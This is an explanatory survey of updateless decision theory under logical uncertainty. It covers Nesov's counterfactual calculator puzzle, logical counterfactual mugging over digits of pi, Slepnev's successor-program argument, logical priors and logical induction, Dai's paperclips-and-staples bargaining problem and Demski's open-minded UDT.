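The indifference doesn't depend on the calculator's reliability. Let *p* be the prior probability that *Q* is even and *r* the reliability. A player who updates and then weights the other case compares *pr*(1 − *r*) with (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*r*, and the common factors cancel to leave *p* against 1 − *p*. The result is the same as if two equally reliable calculators had disagreed about *Q*. But, as another commenter pointed out, Omega describes the other case *because* its display is different. Omega can describe a case with an "odd" display whether *Q* is even or odd, so hearing about it isn't a second reading of *Q*. If Omega had instead picked a case at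 random from those with the same *Q*, and the display had happened to be "odd", that would have been evidence about *Q*, and the player's probability for "even" would have dropped to one half.

### Counting the evidence twice

An EDT agent that weights cases after updating can also go wrong in an ordinary bet. Suppose a mathematical statement has a prior probability of one half, and the same calculator displays "true". You can bet on the statement, winning $1 if it is true and losing $1,000 if it is false. At 99 per cent confidence, the bet loses $9.01 on average.

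Now suppose that the universe is so large that a million copies of you face this situation, each with their own calculator, and that you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 990,000 of them see "true", and if it is false, 10,000 do. An EDT agent treats its own decision as evidence about what all the copies with the same display will do. If it has already updated, it values betting at

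0.99 × $990,000 − 0.01 × 10,000 × $1,000 = $880,100.

By the prior, however, betting is worth

0.5 × $990,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 × $1,000 = −$4,505,000.

The agent uses the calculator's reliability twice, once to form its belief and again to count the copies, so it bets as if it were about 99.99 per cent sure. One remedy is for the agent to start from its prior and use only the number of copies in each case to update. In Nesov's test the same two steps cancel out instead of reinforcing each other, because the second step concerns people who saw the opposite display.

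A similar bet uses proofs. Let Y1 and Y2 be two unrelated mathematical statements, each with a probability of one half, and let X be the claim that both are true. Half of the million copies try to prove Y1 and half try to prove Y2, and every copy whose statement is true succeeds. You prove Y1, so X now seems to have a probability of one half. Someone offers you and every other copy that proved its statement a bet in which you each receive $1 if X is true and pay $1.50 if it is false.

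An EDT agent may assume that everyone with a successful proof will decide as it does. There are a million such people if X is true but only 500,000 if it is false, so betting seems to be worth $500,000 − $375,000 = $125,000. But before anyone had proved anything, the probability was one quarter that X was true and one half that exactly one of the statements was true. With those probabilities, betting is worth $250,000 − $375,000 = −$125,000.

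So an agent can count evidence twice even when it has learned everything by proof. This argument is weaker than the one about the calculator, as the person who devised it acknowledged, because it requires an agent who has proved Y1 to treat people who have proved Y2 as deciding along with it. If the agent counts only those who proved Y1, there are 500,000 of them whether or not X is true, and it turns the bet down. Someone else pointed out that the example works equally well if the copies measure two unrelated facts about the universe instead of proving two theorems. The double counting comes from which people the agent groups with itself, and it can happen with either measurements or proofs.

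### Counterfactual Proof

Nesov also described a version of the test in which the two cases use different methods. In one, you work out the parity of *Q* by a process that is wrong once in a trillion times, and get "even". In the other, you have only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". According to Nesov, an updateless player still has to use the old calculator's answer on the other sheet.

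He suggested another variant, Counterfactual Proof, in which you have proved your answer. He said you can't be absolutely sure even of a proof, so in the other case you should trust the old calculator over the proof. It seemed to him that knowledge, even from proofs, applies only to the case that produced it.

Suppose a coin decides which of the unequal methods you get, so the calculator case has a prior probability of one half. The probability that you get the calculator, *Q* is odd and the display shows "odd" is ½ × ½ × 0.9 = 0.225. The probability that you get the calculator, *Q* is even and the display shows "odd" is ½ × ½ × 0.1 = 0.025. The updateless player therefore chooses "odd" by 9 to 1. A player who updates and weights the other case by its probability is no longer indifferent. They favour "even" by more than a hundred billion to 1, because their own method is so much more accurate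 than the calculator.

The updateless calculation doesn't use the one-in-a-trillion chance of error, so the player would give the same answer if their method went wrong one time in five or never. Nesov's remark that proofs are fallible therefore doesn't affect the updateless answer, but it makes the case where *Q* is odd sound as if it might still be true. If the proof were infallible, the updateless player would still give that case half the weight, and would have to defend doing so while knowing that the case is contradictory.

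### Is a proof a different kind of thing from a reading?

One reader asked whether mathematics was needed. In their version, a sealed box contains a coin, and an imperfect scanner reports that it landed heads. Omega asks what to write in the case where the coin landed the same way but the scanner reported tails. Nesov agreed that nothing relevant had changed. The box could just as well contain the formula, he said, and the scanner could include a person who types it into a calculator. The reader added that the version with unequal methods could also use a coin and two scanners. Nesov used mathematics because people usually expect logical knowledge to hold in whatever case they are reasoning about, and he wanted to test that expectation.

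Another commenter argued that someone working out 2 + 2 relies on their brain, an imperfect calculator, whether they picture two pairs of dots or go through a proof line by line. If a counterpart's brain gave a different answer, the commenter said, you would still want the counterpart's sheet to show that answer. It is then hard to say what logical knowledge adds to observational knowledge.

Few people would want a sheet to say that 2 + 2 is odd, and the updateless calculation doesn't require it. It gives "odd" only when (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *p*(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *r* > *p*. The other display should therefore decide the answer only if the calculator's reliability exceeds your prior confidence that the number is even. If you were 99.9 per cent sure that a number was even before using a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time, you should have "even" written on both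 sheets. Most people have seen enough small sums to be that sure about 2 + 2. *Q* is different because you knew nothing about it beforehand.

People who think a proof differs in kind from a reading can accept all of this about calculators. They argue that a coin could have landed the other way, but an even number could not have been odd. Proving that *Q* is even therefore rules out the entire bottom row of the table, and an "odd" display in the other case has to be an error. One proposal based on this distinction is to update on computations but not on observations. A UDT agent that followed it would still give weight to a coin's other side, but not to a mathematical possibility it had refuted.

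It is hard to draw a line between observation and computation. Reading a calculator's display is observing the result of a computation, and someone who does a long sum on paper has to read their own writing. Suppose one player looks up the 10,000th digit of pi in a reliable table and another works it out, and both are equally sure that it is 8. If looking it up counts as an observation and working it out as a computation, then under the proposal the first should pay Omega and the second should refuse, even though they know the same things about the digit.

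### Setting the display by hand

Some readers thought the puzzle didn't make clear how the display comes to differ in the other case. One suggested answering "even" if Omega changes only the display, and "odd" if Omega fixes an error inside the calculator. "Odd" is right in the second case because fixing an error could change "even" to "odd" only if *Q* had been odd all along.

Another commenter used causal graphs to make the point. *Q* determines what the calculator shows, apart from random errors, so the graph has an arrow from *Q* to the display. Setting the display by hand cuts that arrow, so the display no longer gives you information about *Q*. The commenter contrasted this with a second formula, *R*, drawn with *Q* from a class of pairs whose values agree 90 per cent of the time. Neither formula causes the other, so there is no arrow between them to cut, and supposing that *R* had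 a different value does give you information about *Q*.

If Omega really copies your case and changes only the display, the dispute disappears. Omega makes your counterpart's calculator show "odd" whether *Q* is even or odd. The copied case exists wherever the calculator first showed "even", which has a weight of 0.495 when *Q* is even and 0.005 when it is odd. The updateless player therefore chooses "even", as do both players who update.

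Nesov's description doesn't fit this reading very well. He defines the other case as all the possible worlds in which you typed in the same formula on the same occasion and the calculator showed "odd". In those worlds, the calculator works as usual, and its display is still evidence about *Q*. But he also says that the two cases differ only in the display and what follows from it, which makes it sound as if someone had changed the display by hand. The commenter who wanted to cut the arrow thought that the discussion had drifted towards a conditional reading, which leaves the arrow in place.

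### A player who has just calculated the digit

In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega announces that the digit is even, and the player calculates it and also gets "even". On Nesov's view, the player should treat this result like the display in the test. They learn from it which case they are in, but they should still consider the odd case when they choose a policy. In an exchange that led to *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, he said that an agent doesn't update on its own mathematical computations either. The agent learns from them what it is and what its actions do, not what is possible in general. If the player gave each parity a prior probability of one half, paying still has an expected value of $4,950, so they pay.

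Anyone who sets the calculation's result directly has to specify what they are changing. If they imagine only that the player's calculation came out "odd", the digit is still even, so Omega still asks for $100 and nobody wins $10,000. To reach the prize, they have to imagine that the digit is odd and that Omega has replaced the player's result with "even". A player who thinks Omega makes such edits learns nothing from the result and should pay. If the player is certain that nobody has edited their calculation, they should conclude that there is no prize and refuse.

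The view that a proof differs in kind also leads to refusing. It treats the odd case as a contradiction that the player has found, so that case can't yield $10,000. This view fits jacobt's objection in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* that the offer isn't well defined. But someone who refuses on this view can also grant that Omega can somehow predict them, and say that the offer no longer gives them a reason to pay.

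Real checks can go wrong, and for an ordinary updating player the amount of error matters. Suppose Omega runs a copy of the player if the digit is odd and leaves the copy's calculation alone, so that a perfect check would reveal the simulation. With the calculator from Nesov's test, a player who sees "even" has a 1 per cent chance of being the copy, so paying is worth

0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1.

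Even a CDT agent that accepts the simulation node should therefore pay, but by a narrow margin. It should refuse if the calculator is right more than 100 times in 101 (about 99.01 per cent). With a method that fails once in a trillion times, the expected loss from paying is almost $100. Nesov's argument has no such threshold, because it never uses the player's result to reduce the weight of the odd case.

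An agent that pays after calculating an even digit can still use arithmetic in other decisions. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, the right decision theory should pay in a counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, but calculate the digit if someone offers a simple bet on it. In the bet, the payoff in each case depends only on what the agent does in that case. A $100 bet at even odds is worth nothing on average to someone who guesses the parity, and $98 to someone who follows the calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. An updateless agent can work this out from its prior, so its policy is to calculate first and bet on the result.

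## Can a reasoner decline to update on mathematics?

An updateless agent can plan to calculate a digit of pi before betting on it, and to pay Omega whatever the calculation shows. To carry out both plans, it has to keep choosing by its old probabilities for the digit even after calculating it. In March 2012 Slepnev argued that any agent willing to bet on digits of pi is committed to doing this.

### Writing a successor

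*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* treats a commitment as a program that one agent writes for another. An AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a program, P, which will meet Omega. P will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI will get whatever P wins or loses. The AI only has to decide whether P pays when asked. Choosing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers the two equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 and it accepts. P will then pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

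Suppose the AI writes no successor and instead becomes more powerful itself. If it calculates the digit and refuses to pay, it does what it would have programmed P not to do. To prevent this, Slepnev would give the agent a logical prior at the start that it never revises when choosing a policy. He found this startling, because the agent would keep accepting bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

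One participant in the discussion thought that logical priors were probably the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but that it is much harder to say which decision theory one should follow oneself. Someone who has already calculated the digit isn't writing a program without knowing the digit, and may never have done so.

The proposal is also demanding. Someone has to specify the logical prior, and the agent has to commit to it late enough to have sensible beliefs about mathematics but before it learns the digit. After proving that the digit is even, the agent must still be able to work out what would follow if the digit were odd.

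Ordinary probability theory can't supply the prior. It gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, so anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of pi.

### Priors over inconsistent theories

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a 2013 search for a prior that would give weight to theories whose inconsistency nobody had yet noticed. The search started from a construction by Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, which begins with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes an axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise, the construction adds either the axiom or its negation at random.

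This process produces only consistent theories, so once the theory contains enough arithmetic, it cannot assign a digit of pi a false value. The participants therefore relaxed the test and required only that a theory have no *short* proof of a contradiction. Theories with an odd digit and theories with an even digit could then both pass. But the process could get stuck, because adding an axiom and adding its negation might both produce a short proof of a contradiction. Adjusting the earlier probabilities to get past such a point might make a statement's probability oscillate forever. The participants gave up on this approach, which left the mugging without a reliable probability for either parity.

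In their second attempt, they gave each theory a "quality" between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check. A statement's quality was the highest quality of any theory containing it. They said that A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone.

The trouble came from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency, so either claim can be added without contradiction. Under the definition, Peano arithmetic therefore counterfactually implies both claims. Omega needs one answer about what the player would do if the digit were even, and a definition that allows opposite answers may not provide one.

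The third attempt, which the notes call successful, samples proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length, and discards the invalid ones. To predict what would happen if the agent ran a certain program, it uses the proofs that assume the agent runs that program and end with a statement about the agent's utility. The probability of each outcome is its share of those proofs. This also works in an inconsistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi. The agent weights several theories, combines their results and runs the program with the highest expected utility. Because it chooses a program rather than an answer, it can choose one that calculates the digit when someone offers a simple bet.

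Given a suitable prior, this agent pays Omega. But that prior consists of the weights on the theories, which someone still has to choose. The method also relies on contradictions being hard to derive. If a short proof refutes the added claim, short proofs in that theory can also show that paying wins any amount at all.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains the idea with bets. While a process slowly proves theorems, the reasoner assigns probabilities to statements the process hasn't reached, and bookies bet against those probabilities. A perfectly coherent reasoner would never accept bets that were certain to lose money, but avoiding all such bets requires knowing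 every logical consequence of one's beliefs. A *logical inductor* only has to ensure that no bookie with an efficient method can win unlimited amounts from it while risking a limited amount.

This is enough for the inductor to learn patterns. If it kept giving far too high a probability to a 7 in distant positions of pi, a bookie could keep winning by betting against it on one position after another. It therefore eventually gives each possible value of a very distant digit a probability of about one tenth, long before anyone calculates that digit. The probability that the digit is even then comes to one half, the figure Nesov's player uses.

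A comment on Yuan's article outlines the algorithm, which simulates all the efficient bookies and combines them, with weights, into one super-bookie. The bookies must change their bets smoothly as the probabilities change, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are probabilities at which the super-bookie would not bet. The inductor adopts these probabilities. If the super-bookie can't exploit the inductor, none of the individual bookies can.

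In the mugging, a logical inductor assigns a reasonable probability to the digit being even, but it revises that probability as proofs arrive. An agent that always uses the latest probability will refuse to pay once it has seen a proof that the digit is even.

### A reasoner that sees no proofs

A *universal inductor* is a logical inductor that never receives any theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why withholding theorems doesn't make it updateless about mathematics. A universal inductor is uncertain about which theory describes its world, but not about what a computation will output. A short program can produce all the digits of pi, while a sequence that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. So after seeing enough of the early digits, a powerful universal inductor already expects the later ones to be those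 of pi.

Suppose that each extra bit of description halves a sequence's weight, and that changing the millionth digit takes 20 extra bits to describe. The altered sequence then has about a millionth of the weight of the true one. If the digit is really even, paying Omega is worth about one cent minus $100.

An agent that uses the limit of such an inductor, meaning the beliefs the inductor would reach after running forever, does surprisingly well against some Omegas. If the digit is odd, the agent is nearly certain of this, so it expects a policy of paying to cost almost nothing, and the policy may win $10,000. The agent adopts the policy, and an Omega that only reads the policy awards the prize. If the digit is even, the agent refuses to pay and keeps its $100. If odd and even are equally likely, the agent wins $5,000 on average, the same as a player who pays only when a check contradicts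 Omega.

To prevent this, Omega has to make the inductor believe a false digit. Bookies may calculate the digit by familiar methods, by undiscovered methods, in encrypted form or by random sampling. Others may check their own work for tampering. Omega would have to find and alter all of them, along with everything else in mathematics that they might use to detect the change.

If Omega alters only the calculations it recognises, its prediction depends on how they are written. Consider two inductors that assign the same probabilities in every real situation. In one, the most influential bookies calculate the digit in obscure ways. When the digit is odd and Omega makes its edits, this inductor still believes the digit is odd, so it pays and wins the prize. In the other inductor, the calculations are easy to find, so it comes to believe the digit is even, refuses to pay and gets nothing.

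Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove a version of the claim that an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself, for agents that choose a whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The assumption fails if Omega rewards obscure calculations, and an agent that expects to meet such an Omega might gain by modifying itself.

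### Too early or too late

Suppose instead that the agent uses an ordinary logical inductor, but chooses its policy using its beliefs at some early stage and sticks to that policy. With Nesov's stakes, it will pay if its probability for an odd digit at that stage is above 1 in 101.

At the beginning, that probability could be almost anything, because the inductor hasn't had time to correct it. Demski and colleagues therefore call the prior of such an agent "terrible". If the probability is 0.5 per cent, paying looks like a loss of $49.50 and the agent refuses for no good reason. Later, the agent learns that distant digits are about equally likely to be odd or even, and a policy chosen at that stage pays. Once the agent has calculated the digit, a policy chosen after that refuses if the digit is even.

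So there may be a good period in which to choose for the millionth digit, but the timing varies between mathematical facts. By the time the agent can form a sensible opinion about the millionth digit, it has long known the tenth and may still have no useful opinion about some harder question. For the parity of 0 there may be no good period. Nesov doesn't say in the story which stage to use.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes choosing policies with an early-stage inductor, whose ignorance allows it to account for how its choice may be correlated with a predictor's. One refinement is to use the early beliefs only to decide how long to think before choosing. The early beliefs would then have to include a good estimate of their own unreliability, which logical induction doesn't guarantee.

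*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a deeper reason why mathematics is harder to handle than coins. In the usual models, an updateless agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation, so it can write down what to do after each observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. If an agent also learns mathematics over time, its later selves are more capable than the one that made the plan, so the early agent must hand control to a program it doesn't fully understand. Slepnev's AI avoided this problem because it had only one bit to decide.

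Even listing the situations to plan for is difficult. Demski and colleagues suggest treating all of the agent's beliefs at a later time as its observation, but a statement describing them is far too long for the inductor to have given it a probability at the earlier time. They describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat, Bayesian Logical Induction, that extends the early probabilities to these long statements. An updateless agent would also need sensible early beliefs about the consequences of its actions in each situation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would provide them.

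### Paperclips and staples

Slepnev's argument came out of a problem that Wei Dai, who introduced UDT in 2009, had posed a week earlier in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). In the problem, you care only about there being as many paperclips as possible. Omega has found that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it gives you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that cares only about staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. You calculate the digit and find that it is odd.

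The staples maximiser now asks you to hand over control. It points out that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed to a deal in which whoever gets control gives it to the other.

| Arrangement | Paperclips if odd | Paperclips if even | Expected paperclips at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps control | 10¹⁰ | 0 | ½ × 10¹⁰ |
| Each hands over control | 0 | 10²⁰ | ½ × 10²⁰ |

The deal is ten billion times better for you in advance, but once you know that the digit is odd, it gets you nothing. Dai thought his bargaining problem had an advantage over the mugging, which you can't state without saying how Omega predicts what a player would do if the digit were different. You can state the bargaining problem without saying what the staples maximiser would have done with an even digit, although you may have to work that out to decide whether the deal is fair.

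At first, Nesov said you should keep control. He thought of updateless choice as coordination between agents who set aside whatever they don't all know. When a coin decides who gets control, the agents in the two outcomes have seen different results, so they set the result aside. But every agent who can calculate the millionth digit of pi gets the same answer, so they can all use it. They can then rule out the case where the digit is even, so the staples maximiser has nothing to offer you.

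Dai replied by moving the choice to an earlier time. Suppose Omega describes the arrangement before you can calculate the digit, and lets you turn yourself into an agent that will hand over control. It seems right to accept, and Dai asked what decision theory would refuse. Nesov said he no longer knew the correct decision. He was troubled that learning the digit makes both agents worse off in expectation, whatever the digit is. He changed his mind more than once in the discussion.

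Dai also gives a practical version, in which two people building an AI together disagree about its goals. They can agree now on how much weight each person's goals will get, or let the AI set the weights later, when it knows how well it can serve each of them. Weights agreed now will probably look wrong once those facts are known, but by waiting they may lose a deal that both would have welcomed before knowing them.

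### Many digits or one digit many times

One argument for paying in these cases doesn't require a world where pi is different. A participant in the same discussion remarked that about half of all logical coins land heads. If Omega plays a thousand games, each with a different digit of pi, a player who always pays finishes about $4.95 million ahead, all of it in the actual world.

Nesov answered that this is a different problem. A rule for dividing many pies fairly can be good even though taking the whole pie is better when you consider any one pie alone. If the thought experiment contains only one digit, the player can't justify paying by what happens with other digits.

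Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers the opposite case, in which Omega comes back every week and uses the same digit. If the digit is even, someone who always pays will have lost $100,000 after a thousand weeks and will never win anything. The prior calculation hasn't changed, though, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first will begin to have doubts as the weeks go by, and may feel foolish by the hundredth.

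He suggests, without fully endorsing it, a requirement called Eventual Learning. The agent still chooses updatelessly, but it gradually adds what it has learned to the prior it uses, so it eventually takes every fact into account. For example, an agent that uses its beliefs from a year ago will pay for the same even digit for about a year, losing about $5,200, and then stop. If Omega uses a new digit every week that the agent couldn't have calculated a year earlier, the agent will keep paying.

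This compromise handles both series well, but someone still has to choose the delay. The compromise also gives up the consistency that Slepnev wanted, since an agent that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it. Demski answers that this objection takes the agent's prior for granted. A broad prior contains many strange possibilities, such as a world of lizards who reward agents for updating, and if an agent never learns, these possibilities may determine what it does on Earth. He argues that if we're unsure which prior to use, we should want to revise it as we learn more.

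He also discusses the idea that the agent's possible worlds bargain over its policy. The even world might agree to give up $100 so that the odd world gets $10,000, but not to make such payments without limit. As he admits, the mugging itself gives the even world nothing in return, so it would need to gain from some larger deal.

The term "open-minded" originally had a narrower meaning. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people who devised the idea explains that it meant revising one's prior after becoming aware of new possibilities or reflecting on how to set priors. A player who calculates an even digit has not discovered a new possibility, because the prior already included that result. In the original sense, then, the calculation alone would give the player no reason to stop paying.

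### Updating on what Omega holds fixed

Looking at what Omega's prediction depends on may settle how much the player should update. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Every degree of bias is equally likely at first, and Omega lets the player watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. Omega asks for $10 on tails and may give $100 on heads, so paying is the better policy if the probability of tails is below 10/11.

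Suppose ten practice tosses all land tails, which raises the probability of tails on the next toss to 11/12. In version A, Omega bases the prize on what the player would do after seeing these ten tosses. Paying then loses about 83 cents on average (1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10), so even an updateless player refuses. In version B, Omega considers every series of practice tosses the player might have seen, and awards the prize with a probability equal to the overall chance that the player pays. The coin is fair on average, so the updateless player ignores the practice tosses and pays.

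In both versions, the best policy uses exactly the information that Omega holds fixed. If the same is true of mathematics, an agent could update on nearly all of its calculations and keep its old probabilities only for facts that someone may bargain over. For example, it wouldn't have to imagine a world without multiplication to decide on a bargain about the millionth digit of pi.

In one version of the mugging, nobody, including Omega, can calculate the digit on Monday, and everybody can on Tuesday. On Monday Omega estimates how likely the player is to pay if the digit is even, and uses that estimate as the chance of awarding the prize if it is odd. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 given Monday's beliefs, if Omega can tell payers from refusers. Omega alters nobody's calculation and never reasons from a premise it knows to be false. The player should choose a policy based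 on what both of them knew on Monday.

This clears up what Omega predicts, but a player who has calculated an even digit on Tuesday can still object that Monday's estimate is now fixed and that paying only loses $100. The approach requires the agent to foresee which facts will matter. If Omega makes its estimate before the agent has heard of the game, the agent may already have updated on the digit. Demski and colleagues want an agent whose prior makes it behave this way automatically, but don't yet know how to define such a prior for mathematical knowledge.

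### Updating on proofs and refusing

The remaining response is to accept every proof and keep the $100. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* defends this by distinguishing observations from proofs. A UDT agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it sees a coin land tails, it learns which of those worlds it is in, but what the others contain doesn't change. A proof can change what the worlds contain, or show that some were never possible. The agent then has reason to reassess its whole strategy, including the value it gave to the odd case. The commenter didn't know how to balance the assessments made before and after the proof, but thought the answer to this puzzle was probably "don't pay up".

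Under a related proposal, a person can validly suppose something mathematically impossible as long as they don't know that it is false. Someone who has never factorised 3,871 can suppose that it is prime, and conclude that 11,613, which is three times as large, has exactly two prime factors. Once they find that 3,871 is 7 × 7 × 79, they have to drop the supposition and whatever depended on it. This avoids the principle of explosion, because nobody reasons from a statement they know to be false. A player who has calculated that the digit is even can no longer suppose that it is odd, so they have no prize to weigh against the $100.

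The proposal's rule also applies to Omega, though. When the digit is odd, Omega knows this, so it can't suppose that the digit is even in order to predict the player. It would have to reason from what the player knew before calculating, or from what Omega itself knew before looking.

Logical priors also raise practical concerns. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, shares the intuition that one should choose the policy that is best in advance. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they could be trapped by a bad prior and would find it harder to coordinate with one another. In a negotiation, for example, each agent might want to commit before learning what the other will do, and the first to commit would have the least information.

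Someone who updates on proofs can still accept Slepnev's argument about successors. They would write P to pay, but if they had written nothing and calculated an even digit, they would keep their own $100. Similarly, someone who refuses to pay after tails can recommend committing before the toss to pay.
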